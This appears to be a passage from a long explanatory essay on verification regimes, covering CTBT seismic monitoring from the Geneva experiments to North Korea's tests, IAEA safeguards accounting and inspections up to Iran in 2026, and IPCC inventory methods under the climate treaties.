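In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange waveforms too, and the group built its second test around them. Two months before the test began, 28 countries had said they would take part, and the group regretted how few were in Africa and South America (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Finland and Austria helped Zambia and Peru join.

GSETT-2 collected data for 42 days from 22 April 1991. Preliminary results from the Conference on Disarmament (1991) show how much the technology had improved. Satellite, optical-fibre and land links connected the four centres, and fewer than 2 per cent of messages contained format errors. Countries supplied more than 80,000 waveform segments. When the centres asked for extra recordings, their analysts found several hundred signals that the national institutes had not reported. The waveforms also improved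 depth estimates. A data set at IRIS, an American seismological consortium, covers 3,000 events from the test.

The four centres still disagreed despite having more data. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, and more than half of the signals that stations reported matched no event. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts. The calculated positions of larger earthquakes were scattered away from the known plate boundaries. The bulletins usually came out a day or two late.

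The group also admitted that it had not yet addressed how to identify seismic sources, although it considered this crucial for governments that had to monitor a ban. The gap is striking after fifteen years, since the group's mandate included the word "identify". The 1984 results help explain it, because the centres could hardly classify events before they agreed on which events had occurred.

### 1995: one centre and two kinds of station

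For the third test, the group replaced the parallel centres with a single Prototype International Data Center in Arlington, Virginia, to collect and analyse all the data. This removed the need to reconcile several lists, but other governments now had to rely on one staff in the United States. The group brought in scientists from many countries to work there, and national data centres received the results and could check them.

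It also divided the stations by function. Primary stations sent recordings continuously to the centre, which used them to detect events. The centre then asked nearby auxiliary stations for the stretch of recording it needed to locate the event more accurately. A country could contribute an auxiliary station without paying for a permanent high-capacity link, and the centre did not have to search recordings from every station continuously.

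Full operation began on 1 January 1995, with a plan for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), by the group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, reviews the first year. The system ran for the whole year and had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Finding participants had again been harder and slower than expected, and some communication links were inadequate. The centre needed duplicates of its key equipment to reach the intended reliability of 99 per cent or more. The group still had to develop ways of checking that nobody had tampered with the data.

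Ringdal also reported that the network needed much more calibration before it could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres in all continental areas. The CTBT allows an inspection to cover no more than that, so if the uncertainty is greater, inspectors might search the whole permitted area and miss the site of the explosion.

He was judging his own project, so his verdict calls for some caution, but the group had given the evaluation to experts who knew the system and did not operate it. In regions where the planned stations were in place, these experts confirmed the theoretical estimates of what the network could detect and locate with 90 per cent probability. They had no such confirmation for regions where stations were missing. National institutes also made their own checks. NORSAR (1995), for example, compared the centre's reviewed bulletin with the monthly bulletin from its own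 array.

### What the treaty took over

Governments began negotiating the CTBT in January 1994, so the group's last experiment ran during the talks. Two years later, most of the primary stations that negotiators were considering for the treaty were already part of the experiment. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996, a few weeks after the group's final meeting.

The group had worked with a design of about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty provides for 50 and 120. It adds 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations, which listen for very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Of the 337 facilities planned in total, 307 are already running, and the treaty organisation has certified that these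 meet the technical specifications.

The number of seismic stations, 170, happens to equal the upper figure for land posts in the 1958 plan. The Western scientists of 1958 would not rely on stations run by a possible violator. The CTBT lets each host country run its own stations, but digital signatures allow the data centre to detect altered data. Stations in other countries may also record a large event, so a government that faked its data or switched off its instruments would not necessarily hide the event.

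The prototype centre in Arlington ran until February 2000 while the organisation built its permanent one in Vienna. Console recounts that the Arlington centre transferred its software in stages until early 2002, and that many of the group's members later joined the organisation's staff or represented their countries there. The network's output has grown to 36 gigabytes a day.

The treaty also kept the group's division of labour. As Romney and colleagues described it in 1986, every participating country would have access to all the data and would decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. The centre in Vienna goes somewhat further by screening out events that look natural or non-nuclear, using measures such as depth and the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave magnitude. Governments still make the final judgement, so the centre's staff do not have to accuse a member state.

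### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea has carried out every declared nuclear test this century. The network detected all of them, including the first, when many of its stations were not yet in place.

| Date | Body-wave magnitude reported by the Vienna data centre |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
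| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

If North Korean rock behaved like the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the first explosion would have yielded about a third of a kiloton and the last about 160 kilotons. The rock differs, so these figures are rough. Still, the network detected a test well below the five kilotons that the experts of 1958 had used as their standard.

Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but proving that it was nuclear requires detecting radioactive material. After the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon within about two weeks. In 2009 the network found none, presumably because the gas stayed underground. In 2013 a Japanese station detected xenon more than seven weeks after the explosion. A government that waits for such proof before reacting may therefore wait weeks or never get it.

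These detections are better evidence than the group's own evaluations, because North Korea did not plan its tests to suit the network. But North Korea announced every test, used the same site and made no evident attempt to muffle the signal, so the detections are weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a government tried to hide.

### The Senate vote and the Academies' reviews

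By October 1999 the prototype centre had been operating for nearly five years. The US Senate nonetheless rejected the treaty on 13 October, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat with small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons. A better seismic network could detect more small tests, though not all of them, and would not remove any need to test ageing weapons.

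The US National Academies concluded in a 2002 review that, once the network was complete, nobody could confidently hide an underground test of more than one or two kilotons, even with decoupling. They also considered what a country could gain from smaller secret tests. Countries with enough experience to hide one already had advanced weapons, and further testing would add little to the threat they posed. Less experienced countries would struggle to hide enough tests of sufficient size to develop weapons much beyond what they could build without testing.

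A second review, in 2012, found that seismic monitoring had improved substantially over the decade. It also concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions if it paid for the necessary work. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

The Geneva group described what a network would detect. The Academies advised only the US government, so they could weigh that capability against the country's own weapons and adversaries, which the group could not have done because it worked for many governments. Moscow and Beijing had no reason to accept an American panel's view of which tests mattered, so each government had to do that analysis for itself. The Senate voted before the Academies had done theirs.

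American ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these countries can keep the treaty out of force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission runs the network, and its members receive the data.

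### Accusations of very small tests

Recent disputes have concerned explosions at or below the limit of what the network can identify. In a CBS interview broadcast in November 2025, President Trump said that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons deep underground. He gave no dates or locations, so seismologists had no particular recording to examine. The treaty organisation had not announced detecting any such tests.

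The American accusation about Lop Nur in February 2026 was more specific, because it included a place and a date that the treaty organisation could check against its recordings. The organisation found two small events but said they were too weak for it to establish their cause with confidence.

The Geneva group had run into the same difficulty in 1984. After the centres had compared their results, about a tenth of events still had very uncertain locations, and the Conference on Disarmament noted that nearly all of these were weak events that few stations had recorded. The tests of the 1990s confirmed that arrays are the best instruments for detecting weak signals. An array can detect an event that every other station misses, but analysts then have little to compare its recording with.

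Making the network more sensitive will not remove this problem, because the number of earthquakes rises steeply as their size falls. Seismologists describe the relation as

log10(N) = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Extending the relation from the modern count of earthquakes above magnitude 4 down to 2.75, the American figure for the Lop Nur event, yields roughly 130,000 a year. Some of the additional events that a more sensitive network picked up would have clear signals at several stations. Others would be about as faint as the one at Lop Nur, and any of them that happened near a test site could start the same argument.

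Some treaty violations would be too small for any such network of distant seismometers to detect, such as a nuclear experiment that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT inside a steel vessel. Inspectors would need instruments at the test site to prove or disprove an accusation of that kind, and no agreement in force gives them access for that purpose.

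## How experts set what nuclear inspectors must detect

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have regular access to sites, unlike test-ban monitors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check that their civil nuclear material is not diverted to make bombs. The model agreement that the IAEA published for these checks in 1972 gives their objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define "timely" or "significant quantities".

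Experts put numbers on both terms in the 1970s. This gave inspectors a common standard, but their measurements at the largest plants were not precise enough to meet it. In 1991 it also emerged that Iraq had been working on a bomb while inspectors found no problems with the material it had declared.

### The advisory group

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which the IAEA's Director General set up in 1975, did much of this work. ("Safeguards" is the agency's word for its system of checks.) The Director General chooses the members from people nominated by governments and appoints them for three years with their own government's consent. The group began with ten members and now has up to 20, according to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*. Members serve as individuals, but Carlson, an Australian official who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, notes in *SAGSI* that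 most of them work for their own countries' safeguards authorities.

One of the group's first tasks was to turn the wording of the model agreement into quantities that inspectors could use. It also helped write the Safeguards Criteria, which *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014) describes as the basis for how often and how intensively inspectors work. The agency developed the criteria for each type of nuclear plant between 1988 and 1995.

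SAGSI works much less openly than the seismologists in Geneva did. Its reports go only to the Director General and the agency's staff. The Board of Governors, made up of the member countries that oversee the IAEA, does not see them, and since 1989 it has not even received regular outlines of SAGSI's work. Carlson regrets this, but thinks it may be just as well given how political the Board has become. He values SAGSI partly as a "reality check for what Member States will accept". Its advice therefore reflects both what is physically possible and what governments will tolerate, and a country with no national in the group has little way to distinguish them.

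### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The agency calls uranium highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent.

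To decide what counted as timely detection, experts estimated how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. They assumed that it had already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished every other component. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the deadlines the agency adopted.

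| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
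| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the agency's one-month deadline for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is looser. A country that had prepared everything else could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still be too late. The gap is less alarming because the assumption of full preparation is pessimistic. The agency also allows more time in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist.

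SAGSI also recommended that inspectors have a 90 to 95 per cent probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, and that they raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time. The CTBT sets no comparable figures.

### Material unaccounted for

The main method of detection is stocktaking. The operator of a plant measures everything that enters and leaves, and at least once a year measures what is inside. Inspectors check the books and repeat some of the measurements. The quantity they look at is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

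MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If it finds only 240 kg at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg.

At an ordinary power station, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. A MUF of 10 kg could be a theft of more than a significant quantity, or it could come entirely from these errors and losses.

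How much inspectors can learn from material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the usual measurement error. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants and 1 per cent at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. For stored waste it expects 25 per cent.

Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 per cent. The standard deviation of the MUF, written σ, is

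σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody has taken anything, the MUF will exceed 1.645σ, or about 132 kg, in 5 per cent of years. Inspectors who accept a false alarm rate of 5 per cent should therefore raise the alarm at 132 kg. But if someone removes exactly 132 kg, measurement error is as likely to push the MUF below the alarm level as above it, so the inspectors would notice only half the time. To detect a loss with 95 per cent probability, it has to lie another 1.645σ above the alarm level:

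smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This amount is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone took just one, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is such a plant, with a planned output of eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same calculation for Rokkasho and got 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

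To detect the loss of 8 kg from a yearly balance, the operator would have to cut the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Taking stock more often is easier. With a balance every month, about 667 kg would pass through between stocktakings, σ would be about 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. However, a 5 per cent false alarm rate every month gives a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the monthly errors are independent. A thief could also take 2 kg a month, well below the amount inspectors could reliably detect. Adding up the monthly results helps detect these small losses only when the errors are random, because a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction each time.

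Closing a plant every month to clean out and measure its contents would also be expensive. Some operators instead estimate the contents of each tank while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

The IAEA knew about the problem and, Lyman reports, for a time judged large plants by a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which it based on what existing instruments could detect. That standard does not appear in the 1991 Safeguards Criteria. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, grants that some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but suspects that it concealed how poor the accounting was. Replacing the goal did not improve the measurements. Experts can derive a threshold from the amount of material needed for a bomb or from the accuracy of the measurements, and at Rokkasho the two thresholds differ by a factor of about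 30.

### What happens when the books do not balance

Lyman describes two cases in which operators and inspectors handled large discrepancies. In the first, at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder collected in the equipment from 1988 onwards, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The operator could measure the trapped powder from outside only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment. They asked the operator to cut the equipment open, but it refused until an American campaign group made the matter public. The clean-up cost $100 million and brought the MUF below 10 kg by November 1996.

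The other case, at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, was a real loss but not a theft. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Euratom, the European Union inspectorate responsible for Thorp, had the same one-month deadline as the IAEA. In 2001, the operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational. But the plant's accounting staff didn't notice a discrepancy until March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the operator took another month to confirm it. The accountants still noticed before anyone responsible for safety did.

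Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection, as airports have done since the attacks of September 2001. The comparison is weak, because a false alarm at an airport holds up a passenger for a few minutes, while the innocent discrepancy at Tokai took years to resolve. His complaint about delay is stronger, since an alarm has little value if the operator can refuse for years to open the equipment.

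### Seals and cameras

The agency also uses seals and surveillance, which track objects instead of weighing them. Once inspectors have measured a container of plutonium, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving evidence. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they need not measure the contents again. Some seals record each opening electronically. Between visits, cameras record activity in storage rooms and loading areas, and radiation detectors at doorways register nuclear material passing through. Inspectors call the resulting unbroken record of where a measured item has been "continuity of knowledge".

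Seals, cameras and detectors make up for some of the weakness of accounting. An 8 kg theft of plutonium from a plant that handles 8,000 kg would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, but the thief would still have to get it past the detectors. Seals and cameras also counter tricks such as replacing fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of an inspection.

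The Japanese government has used this argument to defend its plants. CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks from a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, says that material balances are still the core of the system. The IAEA partly supports this view, since it calls accounting the measure of fundamental importance and describes seals and surveillance as complements to it. A broken seal may only mean that a forklift hit it, so inspectors have to measure the material again, with the errors that involves, to find out whether any is missing. The chance that a clever operator will deceive a camera is also much harder to calculate than the chance that a material balance will miss a given loss.

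### Is eight kilograms too much?

*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's significant quantities were too high. Other estimates from the period put the plutonium in a simple fission bomb at between 1 and 8 kg, depending mainly on the designers' skill. They put the plutonium core of a modern thermonuclear warhead at 2 to 4 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The Center for Public Integrity calculates that Rokkasho's yearly output would be enough for 2,600 bombs, or about 3 kg each. By the IAEA's measure, it would be enough for 1,000.

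The agency's definition of a significant quantity partly addresses the criticism. The figures are approximate, allow for material lost in processing, and are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. A country making its first bomb to the Nagasaki design might well start with 8 kg and lose a quarter of it as scrap. But a country that needed only 3 kg in the bomb would have to start with 8 kg only if it lost more than 60 per cent in processing. Processing losses therefore justify the figure for a beginner but not for an experienced designer. The critics' argument is stronger, because the agency's time estimates already assume a country that has tested its processes and finished every other part of the bomb.

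Lowering the figure would require inspectors to check more of the stored containers and fuel assemblies and to watch smaller stocks more closely. But it would change almost nothing at a large reprocessing plant, because the smallest loss they could reliably detect from the yearly balance would still be 263 kg.

### Iraq's hidden programme

These calculations cover only material that a country has declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and their accounts balanced. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider rights to search the country. Inspectors then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never had reason to enter.

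More precise scales would not have exposed the secret programme, because its uranium was never declared. Routine inspections took place at agreed points inside declared plants, and inspectors used the significant quantity to decide how carefully to look there. Experts had focused on whether a country's declaration was correct and paid too little attention to whether it was complete.

Carlson explains that the inspection rules also applied essentially the same checks to similar plants everywhere, so the agency spent most of its effort in the countries with the largest nuclear industries and too little where the risk of a weapons programme was high. The model agreement allowed the agency to consider a country's circumstances, but it had hardly used that provision. Treating every country alike was easy to defend before a board of governments, because the agency did not have to justify sending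 more inspectors to one country than to another.

### Swipes and the Additional Protocol

After the discovery in Iraq, SAGSI recommended ways to strengthen the system, and in 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. An important part was environmental sampling, which can detect activities a country has not declared.

Processing uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls, equipment and clothing and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth. Laboratories then pick out individual particles, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their isotopes. If an operator claims to enrich uranium to 5 per cent and a particle from the plant's wall contains 60 per cent uranium-235, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

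Because the method is so sensitive, contamination is its main source of false alarms. An inspector who visited an enrichment plant last month could carry a particle from it into a laboratory that does no enrichment. The IAEA therefore packs its sampling kits in a clean room and sends inspectors in pairs, with only one handling the cloth used to wipe surfaces. Before entering a site, the inspectors swipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory analysing the samples can check for particles they brought with them.

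Member states let the agency test the method at and around their own nuclear sites. Where scientists already knew what work a site did, they could check whether the samples reflected it correctly. These field trials served the same purpose as the seismologists' technical tests. The agency began routine sampling in 1996 at places its inspectors could already visit.

Inspectors needed new legal powers to take samples elsewhere. Programme 93+2 separated the measures the agency could take under existing agreements from those that required more authority from states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors may take samples at locations they specify, but they still need the Board's approval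 to sample across a wide area for a plant whose location they don't know.

The protocol allowed the agency to draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency first did so in 1999. Without a protocol, it can conclude only that declared material remains in peaceful use. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, by around 2020 the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 72 countries, was still evaluating 59 others with a protocol, and had drawn only the narrower conclusion for 44 countries without one. An undated IAEA brochure counts 136 states with protocols in force.

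The broader conclusion rests more on judgement than a material balance does. Carlson points out that inspectors can count a declared stock but can never be as certain that something does not exist. A swipe sample can show that someone enriched uranium at a site, but not how much. Governments have to trust the people who weigh such evidence, and Carlson says that this requires governments to understand and accept the method. SAGSI's own reports are secret, which does not help them do so. Lyman feared that the new approach would take effort away from accounting at declared plants, where tonnes of plutonium are known to exist.

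### Iran closes its doors

Since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to use most of these methods in Iran. Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol and had stopped applying it in 2021, but its basic safeguards agreement remained in force and inspectors were still measuring its uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

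Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later bombed the plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Inspectors have never seen the new plant and do not know exactly where it is.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but by late October they had not put the agreement into effect (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred*). Inspectors did return to some undamaged sites (TRT World, *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. By October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi,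 was telling the Security Council that Iran had also failed to provide the access needed at undamaged sites, except the Bushehr power station (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*).

On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that inspectors had visited Bushehr in September and nowhere else. The agency's deadline for highly enriched uranium is one month, but seventeen months had passed since the last estimate of the stock. Libnanews stresses that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion; the uranium may be under rubble.

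Grossi says he has seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. Satellites can help check for rebuilding, but they cannot measure how much uranium is in a tunnel. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge of the stocks at the sites attacked in June 2025. Even if Iran let inspectors back tomorrow, they would have to find and measure the material again, and some of what the explosions scattered might never be accounted for.

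Iran's government cites security, not measurement, as its reason for keeping inspectors out. It has accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States attack Iran, but Grossi rejects this. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2026 that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met. The agency calls the situation unprecedented but holds that Iran is legally obliged to give access.

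The agency's remaining option was political, and in September 2026 its Board found Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. China, Russia and Niger voted against. When the Council met in October, Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda but lost the procedural vote eleven to two, with two abstentions. Both can veto new sanctions, and Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that observers widely expect them to.

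## How the IPCC's counting rules make national climate reports reviewable

The IAEA starts with a country's declaration and then sends inspectors to check it by taking measurements. Climate treaties also start with a declaration, the national inventory, which is a country's yearly account of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals. No inspector could measure the gas from every exhaust pipe, cow and rubbish dump, so outsiders mostly check how the country calculated its figures. They can do this because governments have agreed to use the counting rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

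Shared methods let an expert from Brazil repeat a calculation made in Norway, but they do not force countries to report on time. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, a country that gets a poor review faces no penalty.

### Two kinds of IPCC report

The IPCC is best known for its assessment reports on climate change and has completed six since 1990. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) explains that hundreds of scientists volunteer to write them, and that they assess published research instead of doing their own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it.

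The methods for national inventories come from a much less well-known part of the IPCC, the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which does not check the reports that countries produce. An assessment report might estimate how much methane has warmed the planet, whereas an official in an agriculture ministry can use the task force's guidelines to convert a count of cows into tonnes of methane. The main guidelines date from 2006, and the IPCC updated them with a supplement, the 2019 Refinement. According to the IPCC's *Overview of Activities on 2006 Guidelines* (2021), the task force also keeps a database of emission factors and has offered free inventory software since 2012.

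Governments approve the summary of an assessment report line by line but are less involved in the wording of the inventory guidelines. The title page of the 2019 Refinement describes it as "accepted by the Panel but not approved in detail" (IPCC, 2019).

### The methane from a million cows

Most inventory calculations use the same formula:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data record how much of something a country does, such as how many cows it keeps or how much coal it burns. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit releases. If a country has one million cows and each gives off 100 kg of methane a year, the calculation is

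1,000,000 × 100 kg = 100 million kg = 100 kilotonnes of methane

The guidelines have three levels of detail, called tiers. For Tier 1, the country uses a default emission factor from the guidelines. For Tier 2, it calculates its own factor, for example from what its dairy cows eat and how much milk they give. Tier 3 uses detailed models or direct measurements. Under the guidelines, countries should use the higher tiers for their most important sources and may use Tier 1 for the rest.

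The tier determines which changes an inventory can show. Suppose farmers adopt a feed additive that cuts each cow's methane by a fifth. A Tier 1 calculation would still give 100 kilotonnes, because neither the number of cows nor the default factor has changed. To claim the reduction, the country has to use a higher tier and give reviewers evidence for the lower factor.

Adding methane to carbon dioxide requires a common unit. The IPCC's global warming potential compares the heat that a kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen period with the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Paris reports use a period of 100 years and a value of 28 for methane, so the herd's emissions equal

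100 kilotonnes × 28 = 2.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent

| Rule or period | Value for methane | The same million cows |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 | 21 | 2.1 million tonnes |
| Kyoto Protocol, 2013–2020 | 25 | 2.5 million tonnes |
| Paris Agreement | 28 | 2.8 million tonnes |
| 20-year value from the same IPCC assessment as the 28 | 84 | 8.4 million tonnes |

The first three values differ because scientists revised their estimates. The last is much higher because it covers a shorter period, and methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years in the air. Scientists can calculate the value for any period, but governments chose 100 years based on a judgement about how much the near future matters. Reviewers mainly need every country to use the same value.

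### Errors that matter and errors that cancel

Neither number in the formula is exact. Suppose that the count of cows could be wrong by 5 per cent and the emission factor by 30 per cent. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is

√(5² + 30²) ≈ 30 per cent

The herd's methane therefore lies between about 70 and 130 kilotonnes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the emission factor. Halving the error in the factor reduces the total error to about 16 per cent, while halving the error in the cow count leaves it at about 30 per cent.

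The error in a country's total depends on how much each source contributes. Carbon dioxide from fuel is the easiest to estimate, because companies keep records of the fuel they sell and its carbon content is well known. If the same country also emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel, with an error of 3 per cent, the error in the combined total is a little over 3 per cent. The total is much less certain for a country whose emissions come mostly from farms and forests.

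Most climate targets concern a change over time. If a herd shrinks by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, its emissions fall by 10 per cent whether the true emission factor is 70 kg or 130 kg. A constant error in the factor therefore cancels out when a country compares two years, whereas a badly calibrated scale in a nuclear plant can hide a growing loss. For this reason, reviewers check closely whether a country has used the same method throughout. A government that changed its factor halfway through could report a reduction that never happened, so the guidelines require it to recalculate the earlier years too.

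### From guideline to review

The IPCC cannot require any country to use its methods. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement both call for methods that the IPCC has accepted and the treaty's members have agreed on. In 2018 the Paris members decided that national reports must follow the 2006 guidelines. In 2021 they made the 2019 Refinement optional, so two countries can follow the rules and still use different editions.

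Each country compiles its greenhouse gas inventory, fills in standard tables, explains its methods and sends everything to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The secretariat then brings together experts from other countries, who look for missing emission sources and unexplained jumps, repeat calculations and compare the activity data with other statistics. The experts question national officials and let the government comment on a draft report before publishing the final version.

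Reviewers can catch a wrong emission factor or an omitted industry. They are less able to detect a government that falsifies its basic statistics in a consistent way, because the calculations would still add up.

### Greece loses the right to trade

A bad review could have consequences under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for most industrialised countries. These countries could buy and sell emission allowances only if they had a reliable system for producing inventories. If a country underestimated a source and did not correct the problem, reviewers could replace its figure with their own deliberately cautious estimate.

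Reviewers who visited Greece in 2007 found that it was moving its inventory work between institutions, and they doubted that the new arrangement could produce sound inventories every year. Because they could not penalise Greece themselves, they referred the question to the protocol's Compliance Committee. The committee's enforcement branch ruled in April 2008 that Greece had broken the rules and suspended it from emissions trading. Greece reorganised the work, and the branch lifted the suspension in November.

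In the Greek case, the Kyoto Protocol kept expert review separate from compliance judgement and still produced a result within months. But the dispute was about whether Greece could count its emissions, a fairly technical problem that a willing government could fix. The protocol had less influence over countries that objected to the limits themselves. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, left in December 2012.

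### Reports without penalties

The Paris Agreement covers nearly every country, and each one sets its own target. The agreement requires its review system to be facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive. Reviewers can recommend improvements, but they must not make political judgements or say whether a country's target is ambitious enough. A separate committee can consider cases where a country fails to send a required report. It can hold a dialogue with the government, suggest a plan or publish a finding of fact, but it cannot suspend any rights.

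Countries had to submit their first biennial transparency reports under this system by 31 December 2024. Each report contains or accompanies the national inventory and describes progress towards the country's target. *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, a working paper from the Öko-Institut in Germany, counts 86 parties that met the deadline and another 12 that sent only related information. The UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* gives a slightly higher figure.

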